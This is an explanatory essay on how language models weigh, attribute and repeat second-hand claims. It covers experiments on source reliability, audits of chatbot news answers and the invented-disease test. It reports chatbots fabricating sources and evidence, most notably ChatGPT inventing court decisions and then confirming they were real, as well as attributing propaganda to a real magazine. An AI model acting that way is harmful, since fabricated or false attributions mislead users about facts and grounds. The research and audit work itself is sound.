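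An ideal hearer would discount the less reliable source from the start and drop either source's claim once the tosses contradicted it. Suppose the 95% reliable source says the coin has a 75% chance of landing heads, but only four of 16 tosses land heads. If the report carries no information when it is wrong, the probability that it is right falls from 95% to about 1%, and the hearer should now give heads a probability of 28%.

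Li and colleagues ran this test on six open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and only Qwen3-32B both discounted the unreliable source's claim and dropped it when the tosses contradicted it. Gemma-3-12B discounted the claim but didn't drop it, Qwen3-8B dropped it but hadn't discounted it beforehand, and Llama-3.1-8B did neither. Five of the models also gave a report between 3 and 29 times less weight when asked for the chance of heads on the next toss than when asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred, although the two questions call for the same estimate.

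With reasoning, the models treated tosses consistently, but they differed in how they treated reports. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source and used only the new tosses, Qwen3-32B most often calculated whether the source was likely to be right, and Qwen3.5-122B often averaged the report and the tosses according to the source's accuracy. A model can count tosses, but a report comes with no count, so its value depends on what the model assumes about the source. A system that stores a conclusion should therefore store the evidence with it, including the number of independent reports. Otherwise a later reader, or the same model in its next conversation, can't tell how readily to revise the conclusion.

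### Confident answers under pressure

Researchers often estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found that this can be a poor guide to the model's accuracy when the context is misleading. On 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, its accuracy fell to 33.8% after they added misleading context. In one example, the model always correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other speakers agreed on Jacob Palis.

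The falls were smaller in the main experiments, which covered four models. For each fact, Xu and colleagues also asked about related facts, such as other events in the same person's career, and scored the model as follows:

score = (share of correct answers to the main question) × (geometric mean of the shares for the related questions)

They then compared the top and bottom 35% of the facts that each model had always answered correctly. The table shows how much accuracy the models lost when a single piece of misleading context came from other speakers.

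| Model | Related facts well known | Related facts poorly known |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Knowledge of related facts helped predict which answers would survive, though even the better-supported answers were far from secure. Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually recovered some of the loss, but having it reason step by step before answering sometimes made things worse.

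A model is sometimes right to give way when others disagree. Suppose its answer deserves 95% confidence, and it meets disagreement from a speaker who is right 70% of the time on two-answer questions. The odds fall from 19 to about 8, so the model should keep its answer, now at 89%. Four such speakers would be enough to overturn it if they had reached their view independently, but not if they had copied one another. Xu and colleagues' test measures only whether the model stayed with the truth, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. A fair test would also include cases in which the model starts out wrong and the other speakers are right.

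### What overconfidence costs a speaker

People tend to believe confident speakers, which gives a company some reason to build a chatbot that sounds sure of itself. But in two experiments reported in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that an error in testimony hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken point than if they had been unsure. After an error, the less confident witness could be the more credible one. The researchers think listeners were judging how well each witness's confidence matched their accuracy.

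It is reasonable for listeners to lose more trust in a witness who is wrong when he claimed to be sure than in one who is wrong when he admitted doubt. Suppose they think a witness is either well calibrated or a bluffer, who is right 60% of the time whatever confidence he expresses. When claiming to be 99% sure, a calibrated witness is wrong 1% of the time and a bluffer is wrong 40% of the time, so a single error multiplies the odds that the witness is a bluffer by 40. If he had claimed to be only 60% sure, either type would be equally likely to make the error, and listeners would learn nothing from it about which type he was.

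The penalty for overconfidence depends on somebody discovering the error. In court, a second witness or an opposing lawyer can expose it, but a person who asks a chatbot for an obscure date will usually never learn that the answer was wrong. Each user also sees only a few of the millions of answers a model gives, too few to judge its calibration. The developer can compare thousands of answers with the truth, and so can catch overconfidence much more easily than users can.

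## Telling the reader that a claim is second-hand

A user can learn from a stated probability how likely a claim is to be right, but not what the claim is based on. "The bridge probably opened in 1932" might be based on an archive record or on a guess about when people built bridges in that area. To be honest, a model has to avoid giving a false impression of how it knows something, as well as of how confident it is.

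A second-hand claim stated without qualification misleads when listeners have reason to expect better grounds than the speaker has, as when a chatbot with no tracking data tells a customer that a package will arrive on Tuesday. How much listeners can reasonably expect depends partly on whether they are consulting the speaker as an expert. Being second-hand doesn't by itself make a claim misleading. A teacher can simply state the date of the French Revolution, because her students won't assume she witnessed it.

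### What people may expect of an expert

Jennifer Lackey argued in *Assertion and isolated second-hand knowledge* (2011) that an expert can know something and still be wrong to assert it. In her example, Matilda, an oncologist, has a patient named Derek with severe abdominal pain. His test results arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer, which is true.

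Lackey accepts that Matilda knows the diagnosis, because Nancy is reliable. But she thinks an oncologist should be able to at least partly explain or justify a diagnosis, and Matilda can't. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reduce the argument to three conditions. An expert should not assert a claim if it falls within her expertise, she knows it only from someone else's word, and she knows almost nothing else that bears on it. Lackey calls knowledge that meets the last two conditions isolated and second-hand.

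Some philosophers reply that Matilda doesn't know the diagnosis. Benton, in *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge*, grants that she does, but changes the story to make Nancy a fellow oncologist who sits in on the appointment. Matilda's grounds are the same, yet her statement no longer seems improper, because Nancy can answer Derek's questions. Benton concludes that Derek can expect at most that somebody in the conversation understands the evidence. He also thinks Matilda could speak properly without Nancy there if she added that she had not yet reviewed all the results and would go through them with Derek soon. Lackey holds that the statement would be just as improper if Matilda admitted she had not seen the tests. Benton finds this implausible and attributes any resentment Derek still felt to moral or professional standards.

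Bird and Hills object that science could not work under Lackey's rule. During the COVID-19 pandemic Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, presented figures on infections, variants and vaccines to the public. Other people had done most of the analysis, and his critics never complained about that. The rule also has the odd consequence that Matilda could properly tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer, and that whatever anyone knows is true, but could not properly tell him that he has cancer.

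They still try to explain why Lackey's cases trouble people. In another of her examples, a NASA manager tells a congressional committee why the space shuttle Challenger broke up, based only on a remark by a co-worker. The committee had invited him to apply his own expertise to that question. Nobody would feel cheated if an engineer testifying about nuclear plants mentioned the same cause as an illustration, on her colleagues' word. The manager's credentials also show that he is good at engineering, but not whether he is good at choosing whom to believe, so the committee can't tell from them whether to rely on what he has merely heard.

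Almost everything a text-only model states about the world is second-hand, but much of it is not isolated. A model that has learned from many oncology textbooks can explain how doctors diagnose pancreatic cancer and why the disease is often found late. The same model may have only a date for the opening of an obscure bridge, and nothing to explain it with. Even if Lackey is right, her rule would mainly restrict flat statements of facts like the bridge's opening date.

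A high score on a medical examination is evidence that a model knows medicine, but a model may not use what it knows when it answers. Some models could identify the better of two sources nearly every time, yet ignored the difference in their answers. A user who trusts a model because of its examination results and gets an answer based on one web page is in the same position as the committee. The model should therefore say when it is repeating someone else's assessment instead of making the one the user asked for. If a user asks it to review a contract and it has read only a summary, it must say so. Linking to the full document can then serve some of the same purpose as Nancy sitting in on the appointment.

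### Languages that require the source

In English, a speaker can choose whether to add "they say" or "I hear that". More than a quarter of the world's languages have a grammatical system for marking how the speaker knows something, which linguists call evidentiality. In Tariana, an Amazonian language, a speaker who says that the dog bit the man must add a suffix. According to Aikhenvald's book on evidentiality, the suffix shows whether the speaker saw the event, heard it happen, assumed it or was told about it.

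Aikhenvald (2015) distinguishes six kinds of information that a language's grammar can mark: what the speaker saw, perceived with another sense, inferred from visible results, or assumed by reasoning, what somebody reported ("reported"), and what a named person reported ("quotative"). Languages group these kinds differently. Jarawara has only two forms, one for anything the speaker perceived and one for inferences, assumptions and reports.

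A text-only model speaking Jarawara would need the second form for practically every statement about the world, so listeners would learn very little from it. In Tariana, the model would have to separate what somebody reported from what it worked out itself. That distinction is useful in English too. If a model combines three regional population studies and concludes something about the Americas, it would be false to write that researchers reported that conclusion. The wording should make clear that the model combined the studies itself, because a mistake could be in the studies or in the model's reasoning.

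An evidential suffix indicates where information came from, not how likely it is to be true. A person may be more certain of a date they read in an archive than of a face they glimpsed in the dark, so "according to the archive" does not necessarily express doubt.

### Why courts distrust hearsay

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement that someone made outside the proceedings and that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. The committee notes in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) first list perception, memory and narration as things a court has to consider about any witness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay* breaks these down into whether the witness perceived the event, whether the witness remembered it accurately or put it together from things learned later, and whether the witness used words in their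 ordinary sense. Sincerity is usually added as a fourth consideration.

To help a court judge whether testimony is reliable, a witness should testify under oath, in front of the people deciding the case, and subject to cross-examination. When a witness repeats what someone else said, that other person has done none of this. The comment on Mississippi's hearsay rules, *Article VIII Hearsay*, concedes that evidence that fails these conditions is sometimes more valuable than evidence that meets them. The common law generally banned hearsay but made exceptions for kinds of statement that have some other guarantee of reliability. Under one federal exception, if a person can't testify, a court may admit what they said about their own birth, including the date, although they had no way of knowing it firsthand.

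The same questions apply to the web page that gives 1931 for the bridge. Its author may not have been at the opening, may have misremembered the year, or may have meant the year construction finished. A user can question the model about the date, but the model can't ask the author and can only produce more text, which may sound like a witness confirming the date.

A court can exclude hearsay because the party offering it can often call the original witness instead. A model that excluded second-hand claims could provide almost no information about history or news. Labeling those claims as second-hand is a milder remedy, and the exceptions to the hearsay rule suggest when a model can omit the label. Official registers and established reference works have their own checks, so a model can usually repeat them without comment, but it should label an anonymous recollection.

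Someone who heard a minister make a promise can testify directly that the minister made it. The testimony is hearsay only when a party uses it to prove that what the minister said was true. Similarly, a model with an archive's record in its context has good evidence that the archive gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and somewhat weaker evidence that the bridge opened that year.

### Who answers for what a model states

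Others can hold a person responsible for repeating a claim. Whether anyone is responsible in the same way for a model's answer depends partly on whether the answer is itself testimony.

Most philosophers have defined testimony in a way that excludes machines. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, attributes this to the assumptions that a testifier must intend to testify, be open to judgment as a rational and responsible agent, and be something one can trust rather than merely rely on. Yet drivers believe a navigation system when it announces that a road is closed. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony," for statements that an AI system generates with no other human directly involved and that people experience much as they would a human's. A recorded railway announcement doesn't qualify, because a person composed it.

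Freiman holds the people and institutions behind the system responsible for such statements. He acknowledges that it is hard to identify who is at fault when so many contribute, and he leaves the division of blame to later work.

TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that the difference between model text and human speech matters more than the resemblance. People who assert something stake some of their reputation on it, and others can question them and trace the claim to its source. If David wants to ostracize Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, he should find out whether Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve. TsviBT objects that model text makes this tracing impossible, because its claims come without sources and pass for a consensus. Anyone who publishes such text should therefore not present it as a person's writing.

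LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, based a rule on this argument. Text that a model wrote or substantially revised must go into a marked block that names the model. Authors may still use models for research and light editing. One author asked whether he could instead declare that he stood by a text as much as if he had written it himself, and a moderator replied that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true of them. The rule lets readers see which passages a person wrote, but not where the claims in a model's passages came from.

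TsviBT's argument works less well for text that a reader can test without trusting anyone, such as a computer-checked proof. TsviBT also somewhat understates how far reputation applies to models, since testing firms publish models' error rates and developers lose customers when those rates are bad. But that reputation is based on a model's answers as a whole, and nobody's standing depends on whether the model gets a single date right.

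Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help. A professor might learn something about Soviet media from an essay that a student chose from several versions written by a model. Because the student chose it, the essay might not count as AI-testimony under Freiman's definition, although the professor learned from it in the same way. Bell suggests treating a model as if it were a human testifier, but only for questions where the two are alike in the relevant respects. For example, a user choosing between two AI systems can compare track records and look for bias, as with two human experts. Bell's list of differences includes sincerity, vulnerability to the consequences of one's decisions, and the capacity to be a proper target of resentment, so by Bell's test the comparison should not extend to blame.

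| | Is a model's answer testimony? | Who answers for a false claim in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Freiman | It is "AI-testimony", a separate category | The people and institutions behind the system |
| TsviBT | No | Anyone who publishes it as their own; otherwise nobody |
| Bell | No, but it is useful to treat it as testimony for some questions | Not the model, and the comparison doesn't settle who else |

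These positions are easier to combine if one separates the original claim from the model's report of it. The archive is responsible for its record. The developer is responsible if the model misreports the record or attributes it to the wrong archive. A journalist who prints the answer takes on responsibility to readers. Naming the source helps assign these responsibilities, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the archive or the model made the mistake.

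### Four ways to answer

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model has found nine web pages that give 1931 and one archive record that gives 1932. It could answer in four ways.

| Answer | When it is right | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1932." | Good sources agree, or little depends on the answer | The date rests on one disputed record and the user needs to be sure |
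| "The county archive gives 1932." | The model has the record in its context and the user may want to check it | The model has not seen the record, or leaves out a serious conflict |
| "The bridge is commonly reported to have opened in 1931." | The user wants to know what people say, or many independent sources agree | The reports are copies, or better evidence points elsewhere |
| "I don't know when the bridge opened." | The sources are worthless, or too evenly balanced for the user's purpose | The model has a good source and withholds it |

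Here the model should name the archive. If all nine websites copied one page, there is an 89% probability that 1932 is correct, but the user can't tell from "The county archive gives 1932" whether the model accepts that date. A fuller answer would be: "It probably opened in 1932, the year in the county archive. Nine websites give 1931, but they may all have copied it from one page."

The "commonly reported" version is the most dangerous of the four because it is literally true. Nine pages do give the date as 1931, and a reader would naturally take the phrase as a reason to believe that date, even if all nine pages are copies. In Aikhenvald's terms, the phrase is a "reported" form, which gives no source to examine. A model should use it only when the number of reports really is evidence, and should note when it can't tell whether the reports are independent.

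A model can also overuse attribution. If it writes "according to the archive" but won't say whether the archive is right, it resembles Matilda telling Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer but that she herself can't tell him whether he does. The user asked about the bridge, so if the evidence supports an answer, the model should give one along with the source.

### When a mark tells the reader something

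Nearly everything a text-only model knows is second-hand, but labelling every claim that way gives the reader no information. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true. If it labels all of them second-hand, the reader should still think each claim 90% likely to be true, as without the label.

Now suppose the model labels only claims with weak support, and these include 60 of the 100 false claims and 90 of the 900 true ones. Of the 150 labeled claims, 60% are true. Of the 850 unlabeled claims, just over 95% are true. These figures are invented, but they show that a bare label is evidence about a claim only if true and false claims receive it at different rates.

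Naming a source can help even when the name doesn't affect how likely the claim is to be true, because it tells the reader where to check. So the objection applies more to "sources say" than to "the county archive gives 1932".

A reasonable rule is to mark a claim when knowing its source would change what a sensible reader believes or does. The rule will usually call for a mark in these cases:

- The claim rests on one source, or on several that may have copied one another.
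- Good sources disagree.
- The source has a stake in the answer.
- The reader is about to act on the claim, a mistake would be costly, and the reader could check.
- The reader is likely to think that the model observed, measured or reviewed something when it only read about it.

None of these applies to the capital of France, so the model can simply state it. A developer can tell users once, outside the answers, that the model learned most of what it knows from text. The model can then mark individual claims whose support differs from the usual.

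The last case depends on what the reader assumes, which a model will sometimes misjudge. If it is unsure, it can add a few words, such as "the published trial reports" instead of "we know", without slowing the reader much. If it used full disclaimers for this, readers would learn to skip them.

### Sources that are missing, wrong or invented

A model can follow the rule only if it can identify where a claim came from. It can check the documents in its context, but it often can't tell where knowledge in its weights came from. Training a model to cite its training documents, as Khalifa and colleagues did, only partly solves this.

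If a model names a source without knowing where it learned a claim, it risks adding a false attribution to a claim that may also be false, and the attribution may do more harm. Suppose a reader has no idea whether a bridge opened in 1931 or 1932. If the model attributes 1932 to an archive that is right 95% of the time, the reader should be 95% confident in that date. But if the date really came from a forgotten web page that is right 70% of the time, the reader should be only 70% confident. The false attribution therefore makes the reader overconfident even if the date is right. Saying "I can't say where I learned this" is less impressive but avoids this problem.

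Asking the model to confirm the source is no safeguard. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, holding the people who signed the brief responsible, much as TsviBT would.

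A real source can fail too, if it doesn't support the claim beside it. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang introduced two measures for this in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023):

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / sentences that need support

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

An answer with ten factual sentences and one perfect citation has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. An answer that attaches one good link and three irrelevant ones to every sentence has a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%. Both measures are necessary because a model could raise its precision just by citing less, or its recall just by citing more. Across four AI search engines, average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse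 citations, apparently because the engines with accurate citations stayed closer to the wording of the pages.

Newer products still had serious problems in 2025. For the European Broadcasting Union and BBC study *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the others had them in fewer than 25%. The journalists may have been strict, because the assistants were using their organizations' reporting. But the large difference between products suggests that much of the problem lay in how each company built its assistant rather than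 in a limitation of language models.

Neither citation measure shows whether the model used the page or answered from its weights. If it answered from its weights, the citation is still useful for checking the claim, but it misstates where the answer came from. A developer can test for this by changing the fact in the retrieved page, asking the same question, and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

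Attribution also requires a model to distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on this with 13,000 questions in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). Some questions stated a belief and then asked whether the speaker held it. If a user writes, "I believe the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Do I believe that?", the right answer is yes, although the belief is false. GPT-4o's accuracy on such questions was 98.2% when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the false claim instead of answering whether the user believed it.

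Models did much better when the false belief belonged to a third person. Newer models were right about those beliefs 95% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the user's own. Most claims marked as second-hand come from third parties, so the result is less worrying for citations than the headline figures suggest. The weakness matters more when the user is the source. For example, an AI assistant that records a patient's beliefs about an illness for a doctor should attribute them to the patient, whether or not they are right.

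Training can also make a model less likely to attribute a claim to its source. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the original model almost always named the prompt as its source when it went along with a false fact placed there. After training, it did so less often.

### Developers' rules on honesty

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents describing how their models should behave, and both cover honesty. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This includes white lies and false impressions deliberately created through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude should also be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. The constitution describes honesty as close to an absolute constraint, though it doesn't make it one.

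Under OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025), the assistant should not mislead users, either by making intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would change their understanding. It should also cite sources where appropriate. The spec ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

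The two documents handle fiction and games differently. The Model Spec treats not lying as a default that a user can explicitly turn off. The constitution applies its rule only to sincere assertions, so a role-play the user has set up doesn't count as lying. In most conversations, both rules lead to the same behavior.

Either document would forbid a model that has the archive record from telling a user that the bridge is "commonly reported" to have opened in 1931 with the intent that the user accept the wrong date. OpenAI's ranking also gives some support to marking claims selectively, because it places a confident right answer above a hedged one. But the ranking deals with confidence and doesn't address attribution. "The county archive gives 1932" could be confident or hedged, and the ranking doesn't indicate whether naming the archive makes the answer better.

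A more serious gap is that both prohibitions depend largely on intention. A model that produces a plausible archive reference because such references are common in its training text may not intend to deceive anyone, and philosophers dispute whether it intends anything. Either way, the user gets a false account of the model's grounds. Developers could close the gap with a rule that applies whether or not the model has intentions. The model would name a specific source as its grounds only if that source is in its context and supports the claim. Otherwise, it would describe its grounds in general terms or admit that it can't identify them. Software can check compliance by comparing each citation with the documents the model retrieved.

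## Checking that a model does not make false claims look established

Software can confirm that a cited page contains the claim it is cited for, but not that the page is reliable. A model can therefore cite its sources correctly and still make a false claim look credible. Misinformation laundering means repeating a false claim in a way that hides its weak source and makes it look established, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

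Suppose the only evidence for a disease is one unreviewed paper. A chatbot that describes the disease and adds "according to a single unreviewed paper" may be spreading an error, but the reader can see how weak the evidence is. The reader can't see this if the chatbot just answers "This rare disease results from blue light."

### How a weak claim gains authority

Laundering through a model usually has four stages:

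1. Someone publishes a false claim in a place with little or no checking.
2. A model picks it up in training or through a web search.
3. The model states it fluently, and either omits the source or makes it sound better than it is.
4. People repeat the answer in articles and posts, which later models read.

The fourth stage makes the process a loop, a kind of circular reporting with a model as one of the links.

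Weak sources are often easier for models to reach than good ones. *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI*, from the advocacy site Pressing Issues, reports a consultancy's study of more than 150 websites. AI companies' web crawlers could reach about 90% of the content on sites with very low factual ratings, but only 50% on highly rated sites, because many good publishers block the crawlers. Some people also build sites for chatbots to find. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes one such site, the Ballot Brief, which one man runs with the help of AI. In Washington Post tests quoted in the article, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the US election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

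NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives an example of the third stage. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France in 2025 were staying there illegally, Meta AI answered that the claim came from a report in the French magazine Le Point. The magazine never published such a report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. Naming Le Point made the claim look better supported than naming no source would have.

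### The invented disease

Bixonimania is the best-documented case because it was a deliberate test. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented the disease with her team to see whether false medical information would reach chatbots. Its supposed symptoms are sore eyes and pink or darkened eyelids, supposedly caused by blue light from screens.

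| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | The team publishes two blog posts about bixonimania |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real |
| April 26, 2024 | The first fake paper appears on Preprints.org, which posts papers before peer review |
| May 6, 2024 | The second fake paper appears there |
| November 27, 2024 | A medical journal publishes an article that describes bixonimania as an emerging condition |
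| March 30, 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| April 10, 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second paper |

Anyone who read the papers would have found them hard to believe. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), reports that its program was 92% accurate and calls this impressive because "this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise, and labels one of its references fictional. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". Both name the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, known for "advanced trickery", as their funder. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser".

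The content is wrong too. The "blue light" has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometers, which is mostly green, yellow and red. The second paper reports the strongest effect in people with skin types Q and Z, which don't exist, because the scale runs from I to VI.

However, neither abstract states that the work is invented. Search tools often give a model only an abstract or a short extract, so a model could have seen the claim without the warnings. Reading the whole paper might not have helped much either, since Slocum and colleagues' notices did little to reduce belief in plausible falsehoods during training.

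Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* draws on a report in *Nature* to describe how chatbots answered questions about the invented disease, bixonimania, in April 2024. Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light causes it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of the questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discolored eyelids and blue light.

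In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes how a chatbot could suggest bixonimania, the made-up disease, without the user naming it. Given only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, it went through other conditions and eventually suggested bixonimania. An audit limited to one question would have missed this.

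She designed the experiment around training data, though she did not expect the papers to get into language models. Much of that data comes from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The April answers probably came too soon to be the result of training, since developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it. Copilot and Gemini could search the web, so they probably found the pages that way. If so, better filtering of training text would not have prevented these answers.

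People then supplied the fourth stage. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. It reported no cases of bixonimania, but its discussion called the disease "an emerging form" of periorbital melanosis, linked it to blue light, and said research on the mechanism was under way. Nothing shows whether Banchhor and colleagues found the disease through a chatbot or a search engine.

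Anyone who counted documents at that point would have found two blog posts, two papers and a journal article, but they all had a single origin and there were no patients. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the article made language models treat the disease as better established. This is plausible, but she gives no figures for the models' answers before and after the article appeared.

The journal retracted the article after 16 months. Its notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives as its reasons three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and a loss of confidence in the article's accuracy and provenance. The article's authors disagreed with the decision. Eleven days after the retraction, Preprints.org replaced the second fake paper with *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), a notice that the content was fabricated.

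Chatbots could still suggest bixonimania in 2025. After *Nature* described the experiment in April 2026, several of them began to give the right answer, but this is weak evidence that they had become better at judging sources. In the spring of 2024, a chatbot that searched for bixonimania would have found little except the team's own posts and papers, and the papers' abstracts presented the disease as real. A chatbot that searches for it now will find the retraction and many articles about the hoax. Testing whether models have improved would require a new falsehood that nobody has exposed.

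### Three audits from 2026

Bixonimania is a single claim, and its inventors did not measure how often chatbots repeated it. Audits test several products on many claims and count the failures. NPR ran one with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact ran another on claims it was about to check. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarizes an audit of election answers that NewsGuard's researchers described in Politico Magazine.

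| | NPR and NewsGuard | Full Fact | Politico Magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | August | August | September |
| Claims tested | 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies | Claims circulating online that Full Fact was checking | None; the audit looked at the sources of election answers |
| Prompts | 30, with a neutral and a leading question on each story | A neutral question on each claim, before and after the fact check appeared | Election questions, giving 168 answers |
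| Systems | Six chatbots, AI summaries from three search engines, and ordinary results from four | Three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT | Seven chatbots |
| Result | Chatbots debunked the story about 75% of the time | 39 major errors in five months, with no total from which to work out a rate | 48.2% of answers cited a partisan site that looked like local news |

NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analyzed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI's answer about the soldiers did not qualify. Its statement that no official source confirmed the story came only in the sixth paragraph, and readers might well have stopped before then.

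To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, whether or not anyone would click on it. Despite this generous rule, search engines failed more often than chatbots. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's came in between.

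Full Fact's list of errors has 33 entries from before its fact checks appeared and six from afterwards. About four-fifths of the earlier entries concern pictures or videos. Every model that had said a fake photograph of a broken Ryanair window was real later corrected itself. But two Gemini models kept describing an AI-generated image of the Earth as a real picture from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said that he was not the mayor.

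Some of these errors came with invented evidence. ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow matched footage that an Israeli news outlet had posted on October 26, 2024, and it named the street in Tel Aviv. Such detail makes a wrong answer look carefully checked.

The Politico Magazine audit instead measured how often chatbots cited partisan sites and whether they identified them as partisan. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the audit's argument that voters are getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". About 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Readers therefore seldom learned who was behind the information, but the answers were not necessarily false, because partisan sites can report true things. NewsGuard sells reliability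 labels for news sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from how many reliable pages cover a claim. NPR reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. All six chatbots rejected the false claim that Ukraine had bombed one of its own historic monasteries, an event that many news organizations had covered. Full Fact asked its first questions before its own correction existed. An audit's failure rate therefore depends on what is on the web as well as on the model.

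Local elections also tend to have few good sources. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes a later test by NPR. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first for having the most detailed published plan. It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. ChatGPT cited this site or others in the same network in 19 answers, about half. But Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the network, so a shortage of good pages doesn't force a system to rely on bad ones.

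The definition of failure can change a result even more. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports Forum AI's study of four chatbots. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

Refusals also complicate the measurement. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that chatbots repeated a falsehood on 18% of NewsGuard's prompts in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Because they answered only 69% of the prompts in 2024, 26% of their answers (18/69) repeated a falsehood. That rate rose to 35% a year later, so nearly half of the apparent increase came from answering more questions.

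The companies objected, fairly, that Full Fact had tested developer connections instead of the consumer apps, and that two of its three Gemini models were from an older generation. OpenAI added that many prompts contained a link to a social media post instead of the picture itself. A model that can't open the link can only guess what the picture shows, though it should admit that it hasn't seen it. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and found that Gemini consistently debunked them. But Google did this after Full Fact had contacted it, when published fact checks were already available, so the retest can't show how Gemini would have answered earlier.

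The language and wording of a question also matter. A French newspaper found that Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims about France 58% of the time in English and 31% in French, according to Euronews (2025). Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an audit of six chatbots, found that performance differed widely between regions of the world and was poor when a question contained a mistake.

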